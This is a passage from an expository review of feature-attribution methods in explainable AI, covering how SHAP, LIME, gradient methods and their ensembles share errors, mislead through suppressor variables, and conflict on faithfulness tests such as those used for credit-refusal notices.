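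Marques-Silva and Huang chose the numbers in this example to produce the zero, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur in rules that weren't designed to cause them. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier version of the article, they checked all 65,534 rules that give a yes-or-no answer from four yes-or-no features, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. This figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because a rule counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across individual predictions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one about 10% of the time and had the largest score about 0.2% of the time.

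In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found higher rates in two decision trees published by other researchers. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 19.7% of the possible inputs to a medical tree and 16.8% of those to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. They also proved that the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature, so the definition of irrelevance matters in practice to someone who wants a different decision.

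One reply is that SHAP and the logical definition measure different things. In the college example, SHAP divides the gap between this student's 1 and the average of 1.42 among the features. The subject of study matters to that gap because only arts students outside the honours programme raise the average. The logical definition concerns what guarantees a 1, and the subject is irrelevant to that. SHAP also doesn't break its own axioms here. The dummy axiom would require a zero for the subject only if knowing it never changed the expected output, and it often does.

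Huang and Marques-Silva accept that a mismatch between two measures need not be a problem in itself, but they argue that any measure of importance should give a score of zero to a feature with no bearing on the prediction. Their argument is persuasive if people read the scores as the reasons for a decision. The student would then take −0.5 to mean that choosing science had lowered the prediction, even though it would have been 1 in any subject. The argument is less persuasive if people read the scores as a comparison with the average, but few explanations given to students or loan applicants make that comparison clear.

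*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a similar example for a regression model whose inputs and outputs can take any real value, so such examples do not depend on treating categories as numbers. When features are related, the logical definition of relevance, like SHAP, depends on which inputs we consider. For the model f = a, where b is a copy of a, only a is relevant if we consider every conceivable input. If we consider only inputs that occur, b = 1 also guarantees the output, so both features are relevant.

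In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same group, makes a narrower criticism. It attributes the flaws to the value function and proposes a new one, but keeps Shapley's rule for dividing the total value among features. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining database query results, also keeps the rule but changes the game it is applied to.

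A simple game of this kind is worth 1 when the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 when they do not. In the college example, it gives honours status a score of 1 and the other two features 0, as the critics want. For the applicant with a guarantor and collateral, it gives each feature 0.5 under both the AND rule and the OR rule, as the original SHAP scores did.

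## Whether the methods make independent errors

When three methods make independent errors and all flag a feature, the chance that the feature matters rises from 30% to 89%. But the methods people usually run often share errors, because many of them reduce to the same calculation on simple models and some give similar results on large neural networks.

### One formula under several names

Take any linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + c, and give every method the same baseline x′. Gradient times input (measured from the baseline), Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement then return identical scores. The proof takes two lines:

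1. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so its value at the input and its average along the path are both wᵢ, and both gradient methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
2. Changing feature i from x′ᵢ to xᵢ adds wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to the output whatever the other features are, so the feature adds this amount in every order, and SHAP's average over the orders is the same.

Occlusion corresponds to the orders in which feature i comes last, so it agrees too. If SHAP fills in missing features with random draws from the data, x′ᵢ becomes the feature's average value, which gives Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the same formula for the conditional value function, but only for independent features.

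With the average applicant as the baseline, all four methods give the inputs of the linear loan formula the same scores of −5, −10, −8 and −1. If an analyst entered the average income as 50 instead of 70, all four would report +5 for income instead of −5. They would still agree, so running more than one method would not help find the mistake.

The match does give some information about the shape of the model. The two methods disagreed on the bent loan formula, where gradient times input gave income 0 points and Integrated Gradients gave it 25, so when they agree, the output probably changes at a fairly steady rate between the baseline and the input. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods they tested gave equivalent results on a shallow network that classified film reviews, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently of its context.

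### Equivalences in neural networks

Some equivalences hold even in networks that are far from linear. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. Ancona and colleagues proved that its most common version, though it looks quite different from a gradient, is a gradient calculation in which the ratio of each unit's output to its input replaces the unit's slope.

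Many networks use only one kind of non-linear unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope and its ratio of output to input are both 1 for positive inputs and both 0 for negative ones. LRP and gradient times input therefore give the same scores on any such network.

If the network also has no constant terms and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give these scores as well, so all four methods agree. Integrated Gradients gives them because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, which makes the gradient the same all along the line from zero to the input.

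In ordinary networks, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients match only approximately, though often closely. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT takes an average at each unit and multiplies the averages together. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two on most of their tasks. The exception was a network that multiplies internal signals by one another, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer add up to the change in output.

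People often try to get independence by pairing a method that uses gradients with one that only alters inputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, showed that this precaution can fail. They compared the gradient-averaging method SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws its copies from a bell curve around the input and fits a plain linear model to the outputs, without LIME's extra weights or its preference for few features. With enough copies, both methods converge to

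Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random copy, Σ describes how the copies spread, and cov(a, f(a)) measures how each feature varies together with the output.

For the one-feature model f(x) = x³, the gradient at x = 1 is 3. If the noisy copies of the input have a standard deviation of 1, SmoothGrad averages the gradient, 3x², over them and gets 6, and the line that C-LIME fits also has a slope of 6. Someone who wanted to know the effect of a very small change in x would get the same wrong answer from both methods.

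SmoothGrad and C-LIME have different sampling errors. The number of perturbed copies of the input that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but faster than the number of features for C-LIME. In experiments, both needed far fewer copies than the theory predicts, and SmoothGrad stabilized with fewer copies than C-LIME. Agreement between the two is therefore good evidence that each has used enough copies.

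Methods can also share errors because they use the same information from the network, such as its gradients. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that training controls a network's outputs but not its gradients, so two models can make the same predictions at infinitely many points and have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(2000x) to the model f = x never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it makes the gradient swing between −1 and 3. The plain gradient and gradient times input would then have the wrong sign at the same points. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients but would hardly be affected, because the swings cancel along the path it integrates over.

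Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older methods for images, share a more serious flaw. Both send a signal back through the network and discard its negative parts. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) cites a proof that both methods essentially reconstruct part of the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. Their heatmaps could therefore agree on the outline of a dog regardless of what the network used to recognise it.

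### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a description that fits eight popular methods at once. Each method approximates the model with a linear function in some neighbourhood of the input:

g* = arg min E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here f is the model, x₀ is the input, and g is a linear function whose coefficients are the scores. The random change ξ defines the neighbourhood of x₀, and ℓ measures how badly g fits f there. The methods differ only in ξ and ℓ.

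| Methods | How they alter the input | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | add random noise (vanishingly small for the plain gradient) | the model's gradients |
| C-LIME | add random noise | the model's outputs |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | scale the whole input by a number from 0 to 1 (close to 1 for gradient times input) | the model's gradients |
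| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | set some features to zero | the model's outputs |

Han and colleagues compared seven of the methods, leaving out C-LIME, on models that predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and loan repayment from 24 facts about an applicant. The explanations from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad resembled each other, as did those from the other five methods. This matches the split Krishna and colleagues had observed.

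A simple vote among the seven methods would tend to favour the larger group five to two, even if the user wanted to know about small changes. The result depends on how many methods of each type researchers happen to have invented.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve in approximating the model over all inputs. Every explanation, however well it fits the model in one neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For a linear model, d is zero, so one explanation can be right everywhere.

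The bent loan formula, which counts income only up to 50, illustrates the theorem. For incomes from 0 to 100, even the best straight line misses income's contribution by 6.25 points somewhere, so d = 6.25. A flat line at 25 points is exactly right for incomes above 50 but 25 points too high at an income of zero.

If the income of someone who earns 60 fell to 40, they would lose five points. The plain gradient implies no loss, and so do SmoothGrad and C-LIME when their copies stay above 50. The three methods agree because they all depend only on the model's behaviour in the same small neighbourhood, and a fourth method limited to that neighbourhood would agree as well.

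The framework excludes DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Grad-CAM, so overlaps between those methods and the eight it covers need separate study.

### The three flags again

We can redo the calculation for three flags without assuming full independence. As before, 30% of features matter, and each method flags 80% of those that matter and 30% of those that do not. For each feature, there is now a 50% chance that the three methods share a single result. Otherwise they err independently.

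The chance that all three flag a feature that matters is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.656

and the chance that they all flag one that does not is

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.164.

Out of 1,000 features, all three methods flag about 197 of the 300 that matter and about 114 of the 700 that don't. A feature flagged by all three therefore has a 63% chance of mattering, compared with 89% for independent methods and 53% for a single method. The second and third methods add 10 percentage points, when independent ones would add 36.

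| Number of methods, all flagging the feature | Independent errors | 50% chance of erring as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% |
| 3 | 89% | 63% |
| 5 | 98% | 62% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 56% |

In the last column, adding methods after the third makes a unanimous result slightly less convincing. If a feature matters, ten independent methods would all flag it only 11% of the time, because at least one would usually miss it. When all ten do flag a feature, the most likely reason is that they are acting as a single method, in which case their agreement is no stronger evidence than a flag from one of them.

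The 50% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the figure for real methods. But even a 10% chance that the methods err together lowers the result for three flags from 89% to 81%.

### Averaging explanations

Some researchers put consilience to practical use by combining several explanations into one, in the hope that the errors cancel. The simplest way is to average the scores. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, justified this with an identity. If there is a true explanation and we measure errors as squared distances from it, then

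average error of the methods = error of their average + disagreement

where disagreement is the methods' average squared distance from their own average.

Suppose the correct score is 10 and two methods give 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, and their average has no error. Their disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from their average, is 4. If they give 12 and 14 instead, the squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The average score of 13 has a squared error of 9, and the disagreement is only 1. The second pair of scores agree more closely, but their average is much further from the correct score.

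The identity holds whether or not the methods err independently, so the error of the averaged explanation is never larger than the methods' average error. That average error cannot be smaller than the methods' disagreement, so if a true explanation exists, a large disagreement proves that some of the methods are wrong. Perfect agreement doesn't limit how large the error can be, and means only that averaging cannot reduce it.

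Beating the average method is a weak test, and the evidence on whether an average of methods beats the best one is mixed. Rieger and Hansen tested averages of five methods on five image networks by covering the highest-scoring regions and measuring how fast the output fell. The averages matched or beat each individual method on all five networks. On one network, the plain average scored 81.1 and the best individual method 77.8, and on another both scored 80.9. In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie (2025) found that a plain average and an average that favoured stable methods were more faithful than either the median or the most stable method alone.

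Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, combined seven explanation methods on each of five image networks. The plain average scored worse than the best single method on both of their faithfulness measures for all five networks. On one network, the attribution scores' correlation with measured changes in the output was 0.24 for the average and 0.31 for Grad-CAM.

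Decker and colleagues' own technique did better than any individual method. For each prediction, it altered the image 50 times, measured the effect on the output, and chose the weights that made the combined explanation best fit those effects. On the same network, this raised the correlation to 0.37. The weights varied from almost 0 to almost 1 between images, so no fixed weighting suited them all. But the improvement came from measuring the model's behaviour, which is different evidence from agreement between methods. Decker and colleagues also warn that "any uniform weakness might also compromise the aggregation", and recommend using a diverse set of methods.

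### What voting assumes

Averages depend on the scale of each method's scores, so other researchers combine rankings by voting. In a Borda count, for example, a feature gets more points the higher each method ranks it, and features are ordered by their total points. The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the methods' rankings, where distance is the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in opposite order.

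The theory behind such votes makes two assumptions. One is that each method produces its ranking independently. The other, called the noise model, is that the rankings scatter around a true one:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

Here π is a method's ranking, π* is the true ranking, d is the distance between them, and γ sets how tightly the rankings cluster. With γ = 0.7, each extra unit of distance roughly halves a ranking's probability.

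The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the methods' rankings. If the methods' errors are independent, we can multiply their probabilities together, and the noise model turns the product into exp(−γ × total distance). The ranking with the smallest total distance is therefore the most probable true ranking. This reasoning fails if three of five methods are near-copies, because the total then counts nearly the same ranking three times.

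The noise model is doubtful for a different reason. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that methods differ because they have different mathematical objectives, and that it is a mistake to treat the differences as measurement noise. Han and colleagues' two groups of methods support this. On a linear model, one group centres on the coefficients and the other on the coefficients times the feature values, so the seven methods do not all scatter around a single ranking.

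### An experiment with ten methods

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a 2026 paper for the ESANN neural network conference, Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter. They applied ten attribution methods to two network designs and four image collections, one of everyday photographs and three of medical images. Each method ranked square patches of the image, and the researchers combined the rankings of the top 20 patches using four voting rules and a plain average.

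Xu and colleagues ran every vote twice, once with all ten methods and once with only the top few explanations, as many as the noise model required. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they used the result of the vote in its place. They measured how far each explanation was from that result and checked whether the distances followed the exponential pattern.

To score an explanation, they covered its 20 patches with the average colour of the dataset. They then recorded the network's remaining accuracy and how many of its predictions stayed the same. Lower figures are better, because covering important patches should disrupt the network. These are their published results for one of the network designs:

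| Measure | Best single method | Plain average | Votes with all ten methods | Filtered votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: remaining accuracy | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Photographs: unchanged predictions | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 to 0.47 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| Skin images: remaining accuracy | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Skin images: unchanged predictions | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

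Four voting rules and four measures give 16 comparisons with the best single method. Votes that included all ten methods did worse than that method in 12 of them. The filtered votes did better in 12 and worse in the other four, all on unchanged predictions for photographs, so Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that filtering consistently improves it.

The best single method is a demanding standard, because identifying it requires running the masking test. Somebody who cannot run the test might still prefer a vote to a method chosen at random, but anyone else could use the method that does best.

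The filter cannot show that the surviving methods are right. It measures each method's distance from the result of the vote, so a tight cluster of methods around a wrong ranking would pass. Xu and colleagues also do not explain in the paper how they identified the top explanations. If they used masking scores, part of the gain came from measured effects rather than agreement.

### Whether dependence matters little

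Xu and colleagues also conclude that a lack of independence does not substantially affect the quality of a vote. To test this, they split the training data into separate parts, trained a model on each, explained every model with several methods, and combined the explanations. The results did not differ meaningfully from those for models trained on the same data. This experiment varied whether the models shared training data, not whether the attribution methods were independent. If the conclusion also held for attribution methods, the objection that they share errors would be much weaker.

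This experiment varied how much training data the models shared, not how much the methods had in common. If a bad baseline causes errors in both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, it does so in every model, so the errors appear on both sides of the comparison and cannot affect the difference between the two sides.

Combining explanations across models addresses another problem, which is that training involves arbitrary choices, such as which of two related features a model relies on. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that averaging explanations over independently trained models cancels out these choices. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that combining the models first and explaining the result works even better, because inaccurate importance scores come mainly from errors in the models. Both techniques help a researcher who wants to know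 which features matter in the world, but an applicant refused by a lender needs an explanation of the one model that made the decision, because averaging over other models would describe something the lender never used.

A proper test would keep the model fixed and compare a vote among closely related methods with a vote among methods from different families, all of similar accuracy. The study's vote among ten methods includes several closely related pairs. Two of these are Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which Neely and colleagues found to be highly correlated, and DeepLIFT and its Shapley version. The others are two methods that cover parts of the image and measure the drop in the model's output, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which both partly reconstruct the image.

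The scoring would also make some shared errors hard to see. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a life-expectancy model by changing the features that each method ranked lowest, which should have little effect on the model's output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

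Xu and colleagues' masking test replaces patches with a fixed colour, much as several of their methods do. The test will not show whether those methods are all wrong about the effect of small changes to the image. If they all overstate a patch's importance because covering it creates a strange image, the test will probably overstate it too.

Even a well-designed experiment might find that dependence between methods does little harm to a vote, because five copies of a good method produce a good result. But the copies also agree when they are wrong, so anyone who treated them as independent would place far too much confidence in their agreement.

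### SHAP and LIME in a credit model

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, audited a lending system that combines two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. They trained the system on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. It uses five models, and a small network combines their predictions. The system scales the SHAP and LIME scores to a common range, averages them, and passes the four highest-ranked features to a language model, which writes a short explanation of the applicant's risk.

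SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten highest-ranked features, but there were only 17 features in total. Two random rankings would share about 5.9 of their top ten on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty.

LIME and SHAP agreed much less on the order of the features. The Kendall correlation for the eight shared features was 0.43, meaning 20 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. With so few features, this is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.18). LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Part of the disagreement may come from the samples, since Pratama and Tseng averaged the SHAP scores over 100 applicants and the LIME scores over 50.

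Changing the model affected the rankings less than changing the method did. The SHAP rankings for the five models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with one another. This is another reason to doubt that an experiment on separately trained models can substitute for one on different methods.

Pratama and Tseng write that averaging two rankings with different orders gives a third that is "not the consensus of anything". For example, if SHAP gives three features scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and LIME gives them 0, 0.6 and 1, the averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The second feature then ranks highest, although neither method ranked it first. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) describes a similar case where one method credits only the first of two features and the other credits only the second. Their average gives both features equal weight, which neither method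 did.

The order matters in this system because only four features reach the language model. The written explanation can then add its own errors. In one case that Pratama and Tseng checked, the text listed the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing as increasing the risk, although all three reduced it according to the averaged scores. It also left out the size of the loan, which had the largest score. They stress that a single case cannot show how often this happens.

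They suggest combining the two methods' top features and ignoring their order, for example by keeping only the features both methods select. This keeps what SHAP and LIME agree on, but a lender who must state the principal reasons for a refusal needs a short list, and the methods' top three have only one feature in common, the size of the loan relative to income.

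## Whether the agreed answer is to the right question

Several methods can agree on an explanation that is correct about the model, and a reader can still draw a false conclusion from it. The methods describe what the model does with its inputs, but people often want to know something else, such as what is linked to a disease or what an applicant should change.

### A feature that only cancels noise

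Suppose a blood test helps diagnose a disease by measuring a substance whose normal level differs between the sexes. The reading is z + d, where z is 1 for patients who have the disease and −1 for those who do not, and d is 1 for one sex and −1 for the other. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so a patient's sex alone does not help diagnose it.

A reading of 2 means the patient is ill and −2 means the patient is healthy, but 0 could mean either. A model that sees only the reading has to guess for half the patients and gets 75% right overall. A model that also sees the patient's sex, coded as d, can subtract it:

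output = reading − sex = (z + d) − d = z

This model is always right. Sex is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar medical case to explain how such features mislead people.

The next table gives the scores for each kind of patient, first for the reading and then for sex. The baseline is the average patient, who has zero for both features.

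| Patient | Reading | Sex | Output | Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, d = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Ill, d = −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Healthy, d = 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Healthy, d = −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

Four methods agree about every patient. For an ill patient with a reading of 0, they attribute the model's output entirely to sex. This attribution is correct for the model, since changing the entry for sex from −1 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude that people of this sex are more prone to the disease. LIME would not reveal this mistake, because a linear fit to this model has coefficients of 1 and −1.

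Conditional SHAP accounts for the link between the two features and still gives sex some of the credit. For the same patient, the expected output is 0 if we know only the reading or only the sex, but 1 if we know both, so the method splits the credit equally between them.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores in a more general case, where both features contain correlated random noise. For every unit of weight on the informative feature, the best linear classifier puts a weight of

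−c × s₁/s₂

on the suppressor. Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and in the suppressor. In one of their illustrations c is 0.8, s₁² is 0.8 and s₂² is 0.5, which makes the suppressor's weight about −1.01. It is then slightly larger than the weight of the feature that carries all the information. Other values make it more than twice as large, so looking only at the top-ranked features is no protection.

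Whenever c is not zero, the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both forms of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. Pixel flipping, a masking test that people use to check other methods, does too. Removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse, and under this test that counts as proof of importance. (The printed formula for Integrated Gradients squares the inputs, which cannot be right for a linear model. The correct formula leads to the same conclusion.)

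Four techniques gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. The simplest is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the blood-test example, the covariance is 1 for the reading and 0 for sex. The others are two measures based on the average output at each value of a feature, and a Shapley value that divides up how well the model fits the target. All four use statistics of the data as well as the model. So not every method credits suppressors, though the methods people usually run do.

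The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* tested this on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The classes differed only in two patches on the left side of the image. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, covered the upper left and upper right corners. Linear classifiers could use the upper right corner to cancel that pattern in the upper left, and were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong.

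Wilming and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated the class-related pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops, levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1. Some methods rated the upper right corner, which contained only distraction, as more important than the lower left, which contained only signal.

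These figures do not measure faithfulness to the model. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is an exact description of the classifier, but the benchmark penalises it for every large weight on the right side of the image. Pattern also had an advantage because it estimates the quantity the researchers used to define the correct answer.

Two versions of Pattern for neural networks scored highest on the benchmark's single-image explanations. However, their heatmap for one image closely matched their heatmap for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. Such a heatmap is useful for learning what distinguishes the two classes, but less useful for understanding one prediction. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method meant to serve both purposes. It starts from a local linear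 fit such as LIME's and uses the data to convert the weights into scores that give suppressors less credit. The method did better than others on a benchmark of non-linear tasks.

### What a correct explanation would be

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the problem arises because researchers usually design an explanation method first and then look for uses for it. LIME's designers, for example, never defined which features LIME should find, so in practice a feature is important if LIME gives it a high score.

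Haufe and colleagues propose that an explanation method should at least have the statistical association property, meaning that it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically related to the target. They argue that people rely on this property, usually without saying so, when they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world. They think suppressors are common in real data. For instance, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, and a model would still need age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure was unusual.

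Suppressors can also mislead an auditor who is looking for discrimination. In the blood-test example, the model's output equals z, which is unrelated to sex, but an auditor could infer from the scores that the model treats the sexes differently. If the auditor then removed sex from the model's inputs, the model would have to rely on the reading alone and would diagnose the disease more often in the sex with the higher normal level. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected characteristic to remove that characteristic's influence from its output.

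Defenders of the usual methods can reply that an explanation of a model need not describe the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the interventional and conditional value functions depends on whether the attributions should be true to the model or to the data.

The blood test also supports this reply. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong sex for an ill patient whose reading is 0. The output changes from 1 to −1, and the patient goes untreated. If an explanation gave sex a score of zero, nobody would have a reason to check the entry. If a clinic stopped recording sex because of that score, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

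The critics accept much of this. Wilming and colleagues agree that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but they think it is not enough. Haufe and colleagues accept that a correct explanation can be defined in several ways. In their examples, a developer wants a list of every input the model uses so they can delete the rest, while a regulator wants to know whether a protected characteristic unduly affects decisions. They say no single explanation can meet both needs, and recommend finding out what people need to know before designing a method.

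There is still dispute about how people will interpret the scores when nobody tells them what the scores measure. Choosing a value function that is "true to the data" does not settle this, since conditional SHAP still gives sex half a point for some patients. Sarpong and Commey describe conditional scores as a measure of predictive importance, and sex does help to predict the disease once the reading is known. The doctor mistook this for a link between sex and the disease.

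### Three tests of faithfulness

Even people who only want to know about the model have to decide what a faithful explanation must get right. An explanation might name only the guarantor for the earlier applicant, who had both a guarantor and collateral. If the lender requires both, the guarantor was necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough, the guarantor was sufficient but not necessary. Whether the explanation is faithful therefore depends on which of the two it claims the guarantor was.

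Shanklin and colleagues compare three published tests. Comprehensiveness corresponds to the first claim and sufficiency to the second, while infidelity checks the scores themselves:

- Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when we remove the named features. A large fall is good.
- Sufficiency is how far the output falls when we keep only the named features. A small fall is good.
- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. A small value is good.

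They built a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They applied the tests to three explanations, treating the two highest-scoring features as the named ones.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Named features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
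| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations does best on one test. The first, which uses the scores that occlusion would give, perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. It comes last on the other two tests because features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. No matter how many methods agreed on the first explanation, their agreement could not show which test it ought to pass.

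Shanklin and colleagues designed this model to make the tests conflict, so it does not show how often they conflict in practice. But because all the figures in the table are exact, the tests cannot be treated as three imperfect measurements of the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such tests in a common form and found that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which response they count in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" does not settle these choices, and that people have to justify them from the purpose of the explanation.

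### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Their main example is the notice that an American lender must send to a refused applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons it lists. Their procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

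The right reference profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the profile should be close to the approval threshold. One of the two example methods in the official guidance similarly compares the applicant with others at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but the bank's illustration used a more favourable one, set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

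Joint effects are a harder case. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 3 for late payments, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry.

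Ranking the factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score is no better in general. If a penalty applied when either of two factors was bad, correcting only one would achieve nothing, so the ranking would leave out both. The ranking can also fail in the original example, where its top two would be the factors that act together. Correcting both would lower the score by only 4, whereas correcting late payments and inquiries would lower it by 5.5. Someone able to correct two factors would do best to correct heavy use of credit and late payments, which would lower the score by 7, but neither ranking selects that pair.

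Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, because the regulations do not say how to treat joint effects. Agreement between methods does not settle it either. If the model represents the joint effect as a product, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both divide the 4 points equally, so both would name late payments and inquiries.

### From one model to the data

Researchers often want to learn from a model which features matter in the world. An explanation can be faithful to one model and still be a poor guide to this, because another model may predict equally well in a different way. For example, if one feature is a copy of another, a model can rely on either.

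Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much explanations vary between models. The study used five kinds of model, trained on 24 datasets. Four were based on decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which is linear. Their average accuracy was similar, ranging from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost, one of the tree models. Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases where all five models predicted the same class, then compared SHAP rankings between pairs of models.

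Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. In predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, prior convictions contributed most to a high-risk rating from XGBoost, while age contributed most to one from logistic regression. In a test on census data, the two models had different top-three features for 199 of 200 people. Sex was regularly among the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor's suspicions could depend on which model the organisation chose.

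Part of the difference between tree and linear models is expected, because tree models, unlike linear ones, can make the effect of one feature depend on another, and their SHAP scores reflect that. But part of it may come from the software, because the study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. When it used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between the two averages was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but using the same method for every model could also have reduced it. Models that predict the same class may also differ in confidence, which would change the scores.

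Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that the problem can arise even when someone retrains the same kind of model on the same data. Their theorem concerns collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated. It shows that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
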